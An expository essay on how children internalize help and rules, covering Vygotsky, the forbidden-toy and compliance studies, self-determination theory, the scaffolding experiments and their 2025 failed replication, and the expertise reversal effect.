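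Van der Veer and van IJzendoorn criticize Vygotsky's distinction between lower and higher functions but do not reject it altogether. They hold that his theory needs some difference in kind between the two, because it describes development as a series of qualitative changes. They think his followers can correct the distinction by treating the lower functions as active and already shaped by culture. On the corrected account, an adult's help changes habits that the child has already formed with other people and with things.

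### Does anything move inside?

In 1993 Lawrence and Valsiner distinguished two ideas that the word "internalization" tends to blur. On the transmission view, the learner receives a copy of what the culture offers. On the transformation view, which they preferred, the learner takes it apart and builds something new. Vygotsky's account of inner speech fits the transformation view, since he thought that talk to oneself becomes clipped and fragmentary as it turns inward. A learner who copies a method should keep the teacher's steps and mistakes, while one who rebuilds it should develop new shortcuts and make different errors.

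Barbara Rogoff rejected the idea that development requires something to cross from outside the child to inside. She studied Girl Scouts selling and delivering cookies. The girls rely on order forms, their mothers and customers, and gradually take on more of the planning. In Rogoff's view, each girl changes by taking part and brings that change to the next occasion. Eugene Matusov added in 1998 that psychologists have no good reason to treat working alone as the goal of development. A child taking a test by herself is still taking part in a social activity, in which adults have decided that nobody may help.

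Matusov's point is a real objection to judging all learning by what someone can do alone, because people also learn when to ask for help. It is less of an objection to withdrawal tests. If two children have done sums with a parent for a month and only one can now do them alone, the children must differ in some way. Rogoff can accept this and call it a change in how the child takes part. The disagreement is then mostly about how to describe the difference, and the test is useful under either description.

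James Wertsch distinguished between mastering a cultural tool, which means learning to use it well, and appropriating it, which means making it one's own. He and the Estonian psychologist Peeter Tulviste interviewed Estonians about the official Soviet history of how their country joined the USSR in 1940. The interviewees' knowledge of this history had survived years of schooling and they could repeat it without help, so by the standard of retention they had internalized it. But they did not believe it, so they had not appropriated it. The difference was easy to see in this case because they had heard a rival account from family and friends and could say which one they accepted.

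### Which words are Vygotsky's

For decades most English-speaking readers knew Vygotsky from two heavily edited books. Gillen (2000), in *Versions of Vygotsky*, compared translations and found that the 1986 edition of *Thought and Language* is less than half the length of the version in the *Collected Works*. Its title is also mistranslated, since the Russian word *rech'* means speech, not language. The editor removed references to Marx and Engels. One passage presents Piaget's remark that hypotheses influence experiments as Vygotsky's own.

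The other book, *Mind in Society* (1978), is a compilation. Its editors acknowledged taking "significant liberties", such as joining passages from separate works and adding material, some of it by other people. Gillen traces the fame of the zone of proximal development to this book and thinks Vygotsky probably regarded the idea as neither original nor especially important. The term "scaffolding" for a teacher's temporary help also came later, from the tutoring studies of the 1970s.

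The historian Anton Yasnitsky and others have found that editors altered some of Vygotsky's Russian texts before publication and inserted parts of different manuscripts into others. Soviet censorship affected his work during his life and after his death, and his former students, by then prominent, cut some texts in the 1960s and 1970s. Many archival papers have become available only recently.

This matters a great deal for understanding what Vygotsky believed, but much less for the experiments. Leont'ev's table of errors was published in English by 1932, long before that editing, and whether cards help an eight-year-old doesn't depend on who first called them signs.

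### A claim that can still be tested

One testable claim in Vygotsky's theory is that people who practice with an external sign learn to manage without it by using a sign of their own, usually words. A shrinking gap between aided and unaided scores cannot test this claim. A better experiment would follow the same children for several months, with one group practicing the forbidden-colors game with cards and another practicing just as long without them. Once the first group could manage without cards, the experimenter would have the children repeat a word aloud while they played. If they had been silently reminding themselves of the rules, this should bring back their errors, and more so than tapping a foot would. Giving the cards back should then remove most of the added errors. If the children had only become better at holding back a forbidden word, repeating a word aloud should increase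 their errors much less.

Lidstone, Meins and Fernyhough (2010) tested whether children aged seven to ten use self-directed speech to plan. Blocking speech at first had no effect on their performance on the Tower of London puzzle, apparently because they were not planning their moves. When the experimenters changed the task so that the children had to plan ahead, those who were repeating a word solved fewer problems than those doing a task without words. On problems of medium difficulty, performance dropped most among the children who talked to themselves most when free to speak. The results link planning to self-directed speech, both aloud and silent. Because the study did not follow the children as they grew, it cannot show whether silent self-directed speech developed from speech aloud.

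## When children keep adults' rules without supervision

A child learning to solve a puzzle or remember a list usually wants the result, but she would rather break many of the rules adults make. If she keeps such a rule when she thinks nobody is watching, she may have made it her own. Since the 1960s, psychologists have studied whether children do this by forbidding a child something attractive, leaving the room and watching through a one-way mirror.

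### The forbidden toy

*Effect of the Severity of Threat on the Devaluation of Forbidden Behavior* (Aronson and Carlsmith, 1963) reports an experiment with 22 children aged about four at the Harvard Preschool. Each child ranked five toys by choosing between them in pairs. The experimenter then forbade the child's second favorite and left for ten minutes. In the mild version, he said he would be annoyed if the child played with it. In the severe version, he said he would be very angry, would take all his toys home and never come back, and would think the child "just a baby". Every child went through both versions, about 45 days apart, and none played with the forbidden toy in either.

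When the experimenter came back, the child ranked the toys again. The table shows how many children now liked the forbidden toy more, the same or less.

| Condition | More | Same | Less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild threat | 4 | 10 | 8 |
| Severe threat | 14 | 8 | 0 |
| No threat, toy taken away | 7 | 4 | 0 |

For the last row, the experimenter tested 11 of the children again and simply took the toy with him when he left. The toy became more attractive here too, so the severe threat probably didn't affect its appeal. The mild threat seems to have counteracted a general tendency to want what was out of reach.

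The effect may have lasted. Of the 11 children who had the mild threat first, five ranked the toy lower 45 days later and one ranked it higher. Of the 11 who had the severe threat first, two ranked it lower and three higher. With so few children, the difference could easily be chance, and a ranking only measures what a child says she likes.

*Long-term behavioral effects of cognitive dissonance* (Jonathan Freedman, 1965) reports an experiment that the psychologist Robert Cialdini recounts in his book *Influence*. Freedman showed boys aged seven to nine an expensive battery-powered robot and four much duller toys, including a baseball glove without a ball. He told all the boys that it was wrong to play with the robot, and told half of them that he would also be very angry and would "have to do something about it" if they did. Then he left the room for a few minutes. In each group, 21 of the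 22 boys left the robot alone.

About six weeks later, a woman took each boy back to the same room for a drawing test. She didn't mention Freedman, and she told the boy he could play with any of the toys while she scored his drawing. Among the boys who played with a toy, 77 percent of those who had heard the severe threat chose the robot, compared with 33 percent of those who had been told only that playing with it was wrong. The severe threat had worked while Freedman was there to carry it out, but much less of the obedience lasted. Nobody could have seen this difference between the groups in the first session, just as nobody can tell how a language model behaves without its training prompt by testing it with the prompt still present.

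The difference is large, but the groups were small, and the percentages leave out boys who didn't play with anything. The experiment also tested the boys with the same toy in the same room, so it is evidence of retention rather than transfer.

In 1973, Mark Lepper tested whether resisting one temptation carries over to a different situation. Second graders first resisted an attractive toy under a mild or a severe threat. Weeks later, with a different adult, they played a game in which they could win a prize only by lying about their score. Children who had resisted under the mild threat cheated less than those under the severe threat, and less than children who had not been forbidden anything.

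### Why a mild threat might last longer

The usual explanation is insufficient justification. A boy who left an appealing robot alone because a man threatened him knows why he did it, but a boy who heard no real threat has to find a reason in himself. He decides that he didn't much want the robot, or that playing with it would be wrong. Aronson and Carlsmith based this explanation on Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance. According to the theory, people find it unpleasant to hold two conflicting thoughts, such as "I like this toy" and "I am not playing with it", and change one of them to relieve the discomfort.

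Daryl Bem's self-perception theory predicts the same result without assuming that the child feels any discomfort. It holds that children work out their own attitudes much as an onlooker would, from what they do and the pressure they are under. The BCcampus textbook chapter *Changing Attitudes by Changing Behavior* explains the forbidden-toy result this way. Liking a toy less is no reason to be honest about a score, so Lepper's result is easier to explain if the child draws a conclusion about herself, perhaps that she is the kind of child who does what she is supposed to.

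Another possible explanation is that the boys simply learned two different rules and followed both correctly. "I will be very angry" gave a boy reason to worry about one man's anger, and that man was gone six weeks later, whereas "It is wrong" still applied after he left. Freedman partly tested this by giving some boys the same warnings but staying in the room. For them the severity of the threat made little difference later, which suggests that the wording was not enough by itself, and that a boy had to resist the robot on his own for the mild warning to have its effect.

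No one seems to have repeated the forbidden-toy experiments on a large scale with a plan registered in advance, but psychologists have done so for a related experiment with adults. In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis and Sleegers, 2024), students wrote essays in favor of a policy they opposed, such as higher tuition fees. Some were told explicitly that they could refuse, and others were just told to write. If pressure gives people an excuse, those told they could refuse should have changed their minds more.

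Buttlar, Solovjeva and colleagues, in *Cognitive Dissonance*, summarize the results from almost 5,000 participants in 19 countries. Students given a choice about writing the essay and students told to write it both moved about one point on a nine-point scale toward the view they had argued for, with almost no difference between them. Students who wrote on a neutral topic moved less, so arguing for a position did have an effect. Critics replied that students who felt freer, whatever their instructions, had changed their minds more. But students were not randomly assigned to feel freer, and people who come to agree with an essay may remember writing it willingly. In *When Replication Fails* (2024), Sleegers and colleagues answered that the critics had found their explanations only after seeing the data, and that many earlier dissonance studies were too small to be reliable.

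This replication is a good reason to doubt the theory behind the forbidden-toy result. It is also some reason to doubt the result itself, which comes from equally small studies of the same period. But the test is indirect, because being told to write an essay is much weaker pressure than a threat, and nobody checked what the students did six weeks later.

### When pressure is too weak, and when it works anyway

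Mild pressure can have a lasting effect only if the child obeys in the first place. Almost all the children in the toy experiments did, but children don't always obey. In *The effects of punishment and appeals for honesty on children's truth-telling behavior* (2015), Talwar, Arruda and Yachison asked 372 children aged four to eight not to peek at a noisy toy behind them. About 80 percent peeked once they were alone, according to the news site PsyPost.

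Before the experimenter asked whether they had peeked, some children heard that they would be in trouble if they had, and some heard that they would be happy with themselves if they told the truth. The appeal to their own standards worked better on children who did not expect punishment, which fits the idea that a threat crowds out other reasons. However, children were also more honest when they heard that telling the truth would make the experimenter happy, which is an external reason.

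A behavior can also continue after the outside inducement that started it is removed. Cialdini describes a study in which Michael Pallak's team asked households in Iowa to save natural gas. Advice and a promise to try had no effect on their consumption. Other households, which were also told that newspapers would name them as public-spirited citizens, cut their use by 12.2 percent in the first month. The researchers then wrote to tell them there would be no publicity after all, and their savings rose to 15.5 percent for the rest of the winter.

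Cialdini suggests that the families could now see the effort as entirely their own. They had also had a month to get used to a cooler house and notice a smaller bill, and either could explain why they continued. A boy who avoids a robot for a few minutes gets no comparable benefit. So an external support may have a more lasting effect when the behavior it starts brings its own rewards.

### Willing and grudging obedience

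Grazyna Kochanska, a psychologist at the University of Iowa, followed families for years and distinguished two kinds of obedience. In committed compliance, the child follows the parent's request eagerly and continues without reminders. In situational compliance, the child cooperates but needs the parent to keep prompting her. *Parenting behaviors that shape child compliance* (2018) makes a similar distinction between willing and coerced compliance, and warns that a child's reasons can be hard to judge.

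Kochanska's team recorded mothers asking their children to put away a large pile of toys and not to touch some especially attractive ones on a shelf. Observers went through the recordings in short segments and used small differences in behavior to judge how the child was complying in each. A child committed to the rule might look at the shelf, say "no, no" to herself and turn away. Later the mother left the room, and the observers recorded whether the child kept to the same rules alone.

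Kochanska, Coy and Murray (2001) observed 108 children at 14, 22, 33 and 45 months. Committed compliance, in which a child obeys without reminders, was associated with keeping the rules when alone. Situational compliance, which depends on constant prompting, was not. This would be expected if prompted obedience ends when the prompting does. But committed compliance and keeping rules alone partly measure the same thing. A child who needs no reminders while her mother is in the room is already regulating herself to some degree, so it is not surprising that she manages without her mother there. The correlation can help identify which children have begun to internalize a rule, but it doesn't explain how they came to do so.

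For older children, researchers have made the temptation stronger. *Children's representations of parents account for multifinality in outcomes of parental control* (2025) describes a guessing game for four-and-a-half-year-olds. To win a prize, the child has to identify stuffed animals hidden under scarves, using only one fingertip and not peeking. The adult leaves for three minutes, and the child can't win without cheating. Every three seconds, observers score whether the child is keeping the rules. (Afterwards the adult apologizes for bringing the wrong animals, and the child plays an easier round until she wins.) The game is a better test than a cleanup because the child has to give up something she wants in order to be honest. Even so, a child may keep the rules because she suspects that the adult will find out if she doesn't.

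### The part played by temperament

Some children are better than others at what psychologists call effortful control, the ability to hold back a strong impulse and do something else instead. *Kindergarten children's attachment security, inhibitory control, and the internalization of rules* cites a study by Kochanska's group in which children with better inhibitory control, a closely related ability, had also internalized more rules. However, mothers supplied both ratings, and a mother who thinks well of her child may rate both higher.

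In the 2001 study, which used observers' scores, children who were more fearful or had better effortful control showed more committed compliance, but mainly when the rule was not to touch something. Temperament made less difference to whether they kept tidying up. A cautious child may leave a shelf alone without caring about the rule, but caution alone is not enough to get a hundred toys put away.

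Temperament also affects how discipline works. Kochanska reported in 1997 that gentle discipline in toddlerhood, with little use of force or threats, predicted a stronger conscience later in fearful children but not in fearless ones. For fearless children, a secure and responsive relationship with the mother was the better predictor. Perhaps a mild rebuke is enough to get a timid child's attention but not a bold one's, and the bold child cooperates because she likes the person asking. Cialdini makes a related point about threats, that how strong a reason needs to be differs from child to child. *Children's representations of parents* offers the child's view of the parent as another explanation for why similar control has different results in different families.

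### From threats to values

Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's self-determination theory replaces the choice between outer and inner control with a graded scale. *Are parents’ motivations to exercise and intention to engage*, a study of family exercise, defines the grades. Applied to the child who checks her sums, they look like this:

| Motivation | Why she checks |
|---|---|
| External | Her parent will be cross if she doesn't |
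| Introjected | She would feel guilty |
| Identified | She thinks it matters that the answers are right |
| Integrated | Being careful is part of who she is |
| Intrinsic | She enjoys hunting for mistakes |

Deci and Ryan call the first two controlled and the other three autonomous. In introjection, for example, a child checks her sums in an empty house because she would feel guilty if she didn't. She passes any test of unsupervised behavior, but she still experiences the rule as pressure and has not adopted it as her own. Guilt can also be an effective motive. According to the exercise study, adults' measured activity is generally associated with autonomous motives and not with controlled ones, yet several studies found that people who exercise to avoid guilt are more active.

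Deci and three colleagues tried to move people along the scale in an experiment published in 1994. Students did a dull task, pressing a key whenever a light appeared on a screen. The experimenter varied three kinds of support: giving a reason for the task, admitting that it was boring, and using inviting rather than pressuring language. The students then had free time, when they could continue the task if they liked. Those who had received at least two kinds of support continued longer. In that group, the students who persisted most also tended to value the task and feel free. Among the rest, those who persisted more tended to enjoy the task less and feel less free, as would be expected if they continued because they felt they ought to.

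Evidence from schools is broader but weaker. *Pathways to Student Motivation*, a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies), found that students report more autonomous motivation when teachers and parents support their autonomy, for example by offering choices and listening to objections. Teachers' support predicted this motivation better than parents' support did, and of the psychological needs that the theory names, feeling competent mattered most. Another meta-analysis, *Need Support and Need Thwarting* (2024), reviews evidence that enjoyment is associated mainly with intrinsic motivation and persistence mainly with identified motivation. A child may therefore keep following a tedious rule without enjoying it if they see its point.

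These findings are not a reason to have fewer rules. *Self-Determination as a Psychological and Positive Youth Development Construct* (2012) distinguishes control, which it links to poorer internalization, from structure, such as clear expectations, which helps children understand how to succeed. Freedman's more successful instruction was also firm. He told the boys that playing with the robot was wrong, without threatening them.

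### Parents, children and shared genes

Most of the research on families and schools is correlational, so cause and effect may be reversed. A student who already likes a subject may find the teacher supportive, and a parent may stop explaining and start threatening because explanations have failed. Genes can also produce a correlation. Impulsive parents may lose their tempers more often and also pass on genes that make their children impulsive, so shouting and impulsiveness would go together even if the shouting had no effect on the child.

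Adoption studies can separate some of these possibilities, because adoptive parents do not pass on their genes to the children they raise. In 1998 O'Connor and colleagues reported that, among adopted children in Colorado, those whose birth mothers had a history of antisocial behavior received harsher parenting from their adoptive parents than the others did. This suggests that the children's inherited tendencies provoked some of the harshness. But this effect explained only a small part of the connection between harsh parenting and bad behavior, and O'Connor and colleagues thought it plausible that harsh parenting also made the children behave worse.

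## Scaffolding: the tutoring studies of the 1970s and their failed replication

The forbidden-toy experiments suggested that children keep a rule longer when an adult uses just enough pressure to make them obey. In the 1970s the psychologist David Wood and his colleagues similarly proposed that a tutor should give a child just enough help to succeed, and less after each success. They compared this help to the scaffolding that builders put up and later take down. Vygotsky had not provided a procedure for giving and withdrawing help, and their work seemed to supply one.

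### A pyramid of 21 blocks

*The role of tutoring in problem solving* (Wood, Bruner and Ross, 1976) describes how one tutor taught 30 children aged three, four and five to build a pyramid from 21 wooden blocks.

Wood (1986), in *Aspects of teaching and learning*, describes the puzzle as a pyramid with five square layers of four blocks each and a single block on top. Two blocks of a layer join by a peg and a hole. If the child has them the right way round, two half-pegs on their edges meet and make a new peg. The other two blocks join in the same way but make a new hole, so the child can push the two pairs together to complete the layer. Any peg fits any hole, so a child can join the blocks in many wrong ways. Four-year-olds cannot build the pyramid by themselves, but most can learn to do much of it.

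The tutor wanted the children to do as much as possible alone, and so talked first and handled the blocks only when talking failed. Wood and colleagues used these sessions to list six things a tutor does for a learner.

Recruitment means getting the child interested in the tutor's task, for instance by joining two blocks while the child watches. Reducing the degrees of freedom means giving the child fewer things to think about. In *The Why?*, a 2002 lecture, Wood recalls mothers who hid a block under a hand so that their child would not get stuck on it. Tutors also keep the child working toward the goal, since a child who has just learned to join pairs may be happy to go on making pairs. They mark critical features, for instance by remarking that a block looks too small to go on top. They control frustration, perhaps by offering an easier step after several failures. They demonstrate by showing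 a cleaner version of what the child has been attempting. The education writer Hendrick, in *We Need to Talk About Scaffolding*, points out that half of these functions concern the child's motivation rather than the puzzle. Teachers who use the idea today often neglect that half.

The comparison with building is partly misleading because builders need the same scaffold each time they put up the same kind of wall, while a child who has learned from a tutor should need less help with the next pyramid. Stone (1998), in *The Metaphor of Scaffolding*, explains that the help described in the 1976 paper was meant to support the child's understanding of the task as well as her finishing the pyramid. According to the 1976 paper, a child has to recognize a solution before she can produce one. Three-year-olds did seem to know what they were aiming for. They usually took apart a construction that looked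 different from the tutor's model and tried again, and Wood reports that they almost never took apart one that looked right.

The 1976 study had no comparison group, so it could describe one tutor's methods but not show that they worked better than others. The paper also did not mention Vygotsky, although Bruner knew his work and had written the introduction to the 1962 English translation of his last book. According to Stone, the first explicit link came in 1979, when the education researcher Courtney Cazden connected scaffolding to Vygotsky's zone of proximal development, the things a child can do only with help. She also extended the metaphor from parents to teachers with a whole class. Bruner and Wood later accepted the connection to Vygotsky. So scaffolding became part of a theory of how thinking develops, although the study behind it concerned one puzzle.

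### More help after failure, less after success

In 1975 Wood and David Middleton had asked mothers to teach the pyramid to their four-year-olds in whatever way they liked. Afterwards each child tried to build it alone. To compare the mothers' styles, the researchers ranked every instruction by how much control it took away from the child. Wood gives these examples:

| Level | Kind of help | Example |
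|---|---|---|
| 1 | General encouragement | "Now you make something" |
| 2 | Specific spoken instruction | "Get four big blocks" |
| 3 | Pointing out the material | Points to the blocks needed |
| 4 | Preparing the next step | Turns two pairs so that the hole faces the peg |
| 5 | Demonstration | Joins the two pairs |

The children who did best alone had mothers who tended to give more help as soon as the child failed to follow an instruction, and less help next time if the child succeeded. For example, if a mother asked for four big blocks and her son picked up a small one, she would point to the right blocks. If he then took them, she would go back to words or simple encouragement for the next instruction. Wood calls this contingent teaching, because each instruction depends on how the child did with the previous one.

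These results do not show that the mothers' teaching caused the children's success. A child who is quick with puzzles gives her mother plenty of successes to respond to, and might learn to build the pyramid no matter how her mother taught her. To rule this out, researchers had to choose at random which children would get contingent teaching.

### The 1978 experiment

Wood, Heather Wood and Middleton ran such an experiment with 32 three-year-olds, eight in each of four groups. In the contingent group, the experimenter moved one level up the scale after a failure and one level down after a success. In the demonstration group, she built the puzzle while the child watched, and in the verbal group, she only talked. In the "swing" group, she alternated between the most and the least explicit help, regardless of how the child was doing. Every child then worked on the same puzzle alone, which made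 the experiment a withdrawal test.

The verbal group shows why clear instructions aren't enough for this puzzle. Every child in the group tried to do what the experimenter asked. When she told them to put the four biggest blocks together, they never chose the smallest ones, and they usually tried to fit pegs into holes. They could begin, but they didn't understand enough to get the pegs and holes in the right places.

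The contingent group did far better than the other three. Hendrick gives effect sizes from d = 3.25 to d = 5.69, where

d = (average of one group − average of the other) ÷ standard deviation

and the standard deviation measures how widely scores vary within a group. If scores follow a bell curve, d = 3.25 means that a child picked at random from the contingent group would beat a child picked from the other group about 99 times in 100. Hendrick calls effects of this size implausible, and it is hard to think of another half-hour of teaching that separates children so completely.

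Stone also noted that nobody had tested the children before the lessons, so the contingent group may have been better at such puzzles from the start. Even with random assignment, groups of eight can easily differ by chance.

Even so, the rule spread through textbooks, teacher-training courses and the checklists that inspectors use to judge lessons. In his 2002 lecture, Wood counted about 20 studies of scaffolding and contingent tutoring and thought they supported the theory fairly well. Hendrick reports that the team that eventually repeated the 1978 experiment counted more strictly and found only two studies that had tested the same idea in a different way, both with small samples, and none that had repeated the original procedure.

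### The replication

Smit, de Kleijn and colleagues (2025), in *What it takes to tutor*, repeated the procedure with 285 three-year-olds, about 70 in each condition. They registered their hypotheses and analyses in advance. They used the same block puzzle, instructions and four kinds of teaching, but replaced the single experimenter with several trained tutors at 26 locations. The scorers did not know which kind of teaching each child had received.

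Contingent teaching brought no advantage. When the children worked alone, the four groups did not differ significantly in performance, efficiency or independence. Even a large sample can produce an unclear result, so the team also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit "no effect" and "some effect". According to Hendrick, these strongly supported "no effect".

The replication probably did not fail because the new tutors carried out the method badly. They followed the contingency rules 68.9 percent of the time, close to the 70 percent that Smit and colleagues give for the original experiment, and the lessons took about as long as in 1978. However, Wood wrote in 1986 that the original experimenter had followed the rules about 85 percent of the time. The 70 and 85 percent figures may measure different things. If 85 percent is the comparable figure, the new tutors followed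 the rules less closely than the original one did. Even then, breaking the rules in about a third of instructions would more plausibly shrink a huge effect than remove it.

Children in the demonstration, verbal and swing groups did about as well in the replication as in 1978, and only the contingent group did worse.

### Why the two experiments disagree

Chance is the simplest explanation. The eight children in the original contingent group attempted the puzzle far more often than children taught the same way in the replication, and Hendrick suggests that they may have been unusually motivated or confident. Contingent teaching may instead have made them more active. Nobody can now check, because the original study did not test the children before the lessons, but if the teaching had caused the activity, it should have done so again in the replication's group, which was nine times as large.

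Nienke Smit, who led the replication, told Hendrick that three-year-olds may not be able to pay attention to the puzzle and the tutor at the same time. Many lost interest, and their command of language varied widely. In pilot sessions the older three-year-olds did much better than the younger ones. This is a reasonable account of why contingent teaching might not suit three-year-olds, but the children in 1978 were also three, so it could explain the disagreement only if children have changed. When Smit wrote to Wood about the results, he replied that "the ecology of infants has changed a lot", though he still thought preschoolers could learn the task. No one has identified a change that would affect only one of the four teaching methods.

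Smit also emphasizes timing. The two rules govern how much help to give but not when to give it, and a tutor has to decide whether a shy child who has not touched the blocks has failed or is still thinking. Wood also found this difficult. In 2002 he said that he had once thought it fairly straightforward to decide when to step in, but no longer did. He had tried to program computers to tutor contingently, and found that every commercial system he looked at stepped in after a fixed time or number of attempts. No fixed limit suits every learner, so he and Heather Wood had their program offer help only when the learner asked for it.

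The five levels may be wrong. They rank a demonstration as more help than talk, but a tutor who dictates every move may leave a child less freedom than one who silently slides a block toward her. Some children in the replication asked for more help as soon as they had received some, because they wanted to finish quickly while the tutor wanted them to become independent.

The problems with timing and with the levels also existed in 1978. They are good reasons to expect the rule to fail, so they make the original success harder to explain and strengthen the case that it was due to chance.

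Neither experiment tested scaffolding as a whole. The contingency rules cover only the amount of control a tutor takes, and a tutor can follow them perfectly while doing nothing to interest the child or calm her down. In Utrecht University's *Different conclusions after replication of famous education research*, Smit likewise says only that scaffolding works less well than people believed, not that it never works. She thinks the mistake was to present it to teachers as a simple step-by-step plan.

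### How responsibility passes to the child

Even if contingent teaching had worked, the experiment would not have explained how a child comes to do for herself what the tutor did for her. The scaffolding metaphor doesn't explain this either, since a finished wall stands without its scaffold but doesn't take over the scaffold's function. Stone's main criticism is that the metaphor is "relatively mute" on how help produces new learning.

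Researchers often name this step without explaining it. In 1986 Judith Langer and Arthur Applebee listed "internalization" as one of five parts of good classroom scaffolding, but they described only what the teacher does, which is to gradually withdraw support and transfer control. Other critics whom Stone discusses objected that the metaphor suggests a child adding pieces to a fixed structure, when learning often means seeing the whole task differently. Yrjö Engeström, for example, complained that scaffolding is "restricted to the acquisition of the given".

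Wood gave pairs of six-year-olds some coins and asked whether they had enough to buy an eraser for 18 pence. In one pair, which he filmed, a boy called Lee counted a ten-pence coin as one and decided they didn't have enough. His partner, a girl, picked up the coin, told him it was ten, and slowly counted the pennies on from there. On his next try Lee started from ten as well. Wood, who had deliberately chosen children on the verge of grasping the idea, reported that Lee could do a variety of such problems alone the following day. The film shows all the help the girl gave, but not whether Lee now understood that one coin can stand for ten pennies or had picked up a rule about where to start counting. His success on varied problems favors understanding.

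Children recognize a correct layer before they can build one, which suggests part of an answer. A child who can tell that her construction looks wrong has a way to correct herself and keep practicing after the tutor leaves. This would explain how she takes over the tutor's job of marking mistakes. It is less clear how she would take over the job of simplifying the task, since she would already have to know which block was distracting her in order to hide it from herself.

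Stone proposes studying more closely how adult and child communicate, including what the child has to infer from remarks she only partly understands. The verbal group in the 1978 study partly fits this account. Those children worked out a plan from instructions they did not fully understand, but spoken instruction alone was not enough for them to build a pyramid.

Children also control more of the process than the scaffolding metaphor implies. In recordings of three-year-olds at home, the language researcher Gordon Wells found that the children started 70 percent of the exchanges with their parents. To the criticism that scaffolding makes the child passive, Wood replies that a contingent tutor bases every move on the learner's last one. But the tutor still decides when the child has failed, and to work alone, the child has to learn to judge that herself.

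### Evidence for help and evidence for fading

To find out whether scaffolded children learn because the help fades, researchers need to compare children whose help shrinks with children who get similar help that does not shrink, then test both groups working alone. Teachers often take the children's learning itself as evidence that fading caused it, but almost any useful instruction can help children learn.

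Studies of families usually cannot make that comparison. Stone describes Patricia Greenfield's observations of mothers in southern Mexico teaching their daughters to weave. As a girl gained experience, her mother guided her less often with hands and words together and more often with words alone. In another study, mothers rolling a ball back and forth with their babies held out their hands to show they were ready to catch it, and did so less as the babies mastered the game. In both cases the help faded because the child had improved. The observations don't show that the fading was necessary for the improvement, though the help may have been.

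Reciprocal teaching is a stronger case for scaffolding in general. Annemarie Palincsar and Ann Brown developed this method in the 1980s. A teacher and a small group of poor readers take turns summarizing a passage, asking questions about it, clarifying it and predicting what comes next. The teacher does most of this at first and gradually hands it over to the students. Students improved on reading tests, including standardized tests taken two months or more after the lessons. But they had also learned four useful strategies and practiced them for about 20 days, and Palincsar and Brown gave the strategies and the practice some of the credit.

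Two experiments from the early 1990s came closer to isolating contingent help. Pacifici and Bearison had 29 three-year-olds work on a jigsaw-like puzzle, 9 with their mothers and 20 with an experimenter who adjusted her prompts to each success or failure. Both groups improved on a different puzzle, and the experimenter's group improved more. The experimenter followed the contingency rules more closely than the mothers did, but she was also a trained researcher and not the child's parent, and those differences could also explain the larger improvement.

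Day and Cordon taught 64 third graders to predict which way a balance scale would tip. The children whose teacher matched help to their last answer learned faster and retained more than the others, even after allowing for differences in impulsiveness, independence and verbal intelligence. This is the best evidence for contingency, but the children were about five years older than those in the replication. Smit's suggestion about attention would predict that contingency helps older children more, but one study of 64 children is not enough to establish this.

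The replication included a rough test of fading. Tutors in the demonstration condition gave full help throughout and then none at all, while those in the contingent condition reduced their help whenever the child succeeded. The two groups did equally well alone, so ending help abruptly did no more harm than reducing it gradually, at least with this puzzle and at this age. The comparison is imperfect because contingent help fades only when a child succeeds, and a child who keeps failing gets full demonstrations to the end. A tutor could instead reduce help on a fixed schedule, as developers sometimes do with a language model's instructions during training, but neither pyramid experiment tested this.

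There is more evidence on support from computer programs, because they can give thousands of students the same hints and prompts. *Synthesizing Results From Empirical Research on Computer-Based Scaffolding in STEM Education* (Belland, Walker, Kim and Lefler, 2017) combined 144 experiments with learners from primary school to adulthood. Students with the support scored on average 0.46 standard deviations higher than those without it. By the same calculation as before, a student with support would outscore one without it about 63 times in 100. That is a useful gain, and far more believable than the earlier figure of 99.

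The benefit was about as large in programs that kept their support constant as in programs that changed it over time, and how programs decided when to change it made no difference either. These comparisons are between separate studies that also differ in subject, age and length, so they could hide a modest benefit of fading. Average test scores also don't show whether students were still using a method on their own months later. But if fading were what made students independent, programs without it should have done noticeably worse.

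## Why guidance that helps beginners can hinder experts

In the expertise reversal effect, guidance that helps beginners learn makes people who already know the material learn less than they would without it. This is one reason for a teacher to remove hints as students learn the material, even if students learn about as much from a program whose hints stay constant as from one whose hints fade.

Kalyuga's (2007) *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction* uses "expert" for anyone who is fluent at one specific kind of task, so even a preschooler can be an expert at folding paper. The reversal is a change in which teaching method suits learners better as they gain expertise. Experts usually still do better than beginners under every method, according to Chartered College's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications*.

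### Two sources of direction

Slava Kalyuga, an education researcher at the University of New South Wales, attributes the effect to the limits of working memory, which holds whatever a person is thinking about. It has room for only a few new items at a time. Long-term memory is far larger and contains schemas, organized pieces of knowledge that let a person treat many items as one. Someone who knows that 25 × 4 is 100 can quickly work out 25 × 25 × 4 in her head, while someone who doesn't has to calculate 25 × 25 and then multiply 625 by 4.

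Schemas also direct a person's attention and help her decide what to do next. A beginner working alone has no schema, so she tries one thing after another, which uses up the working memory she needs for learning. Step-by-step guidance partly substitutes for the missing schema. Once she has her own schema, the guidance becomes a second source of direction. If she can't ignore it, she has to compare it with what she knows and resolve any differences, which leaves less working memory for learning anything new.

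In a 2010 study by Oksa and colleagues, people read extracts from Shakespeare with or without a modern translation and notes on each line. Novices learned more with the notes, but Shakespeare experts did better without them. Experts who had the notes couldn't help checking them against their own interpretations, and rated the reading as more demanding than experts without notes did.

### The cutting-speed chart

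An early experiment followed trade apprentices as they learned to use a chart that shows how fast to run a drill or lathe. *When using sound with a text or picture is not beneficial* (Kalyuga, 2000) describes the materials. In the narrated version, an apprentice clicked on a step such as "Select the cutting speed" and heard an explanation through headphones while the computer highlighted the relevant part of the chart. Another version showed only the chart, with no step headings, explanations or highlights. Kalyuga et al. also tried written text and a combination of written and spoken text at this stage.

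At first the apprentices found the chart alone hardest to understand. On a multiple-choice test, those who also had narration scored 1.18 standard deviations higher than those with only the chart. By the calculation used for the pyramid experiment, an apprentice with narration would outscore one with only the chart about 80 times in 100.

All the apprentices then did the same computer training. After two sessions, the narrated version no longer had an advantage. After another session, the apprentices with the bare chart scored 0.62 standard deviations higher than those with narration and rated their version as easier. Kalyuga counts 30 learners in the first comparison and 38 in the last, presumably because some apprentices who started with written text joined the later groups.

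The experimenters also changed the narration between the first comparison and the last, so that by the end it started automatically and ran without a break. Both groups then saw their materials for 45 seconds, the time it took to speak all the explanations. Apprentices with only the chart could use that time as they liked, while those with narration had to follow at the voice's pace. The experiment is therefore good evidence that unavoidable guidance can hinder experts, but weaker evidence about guidance they can skip. Kalyuga recommends letting experienced learners turn the sound off.

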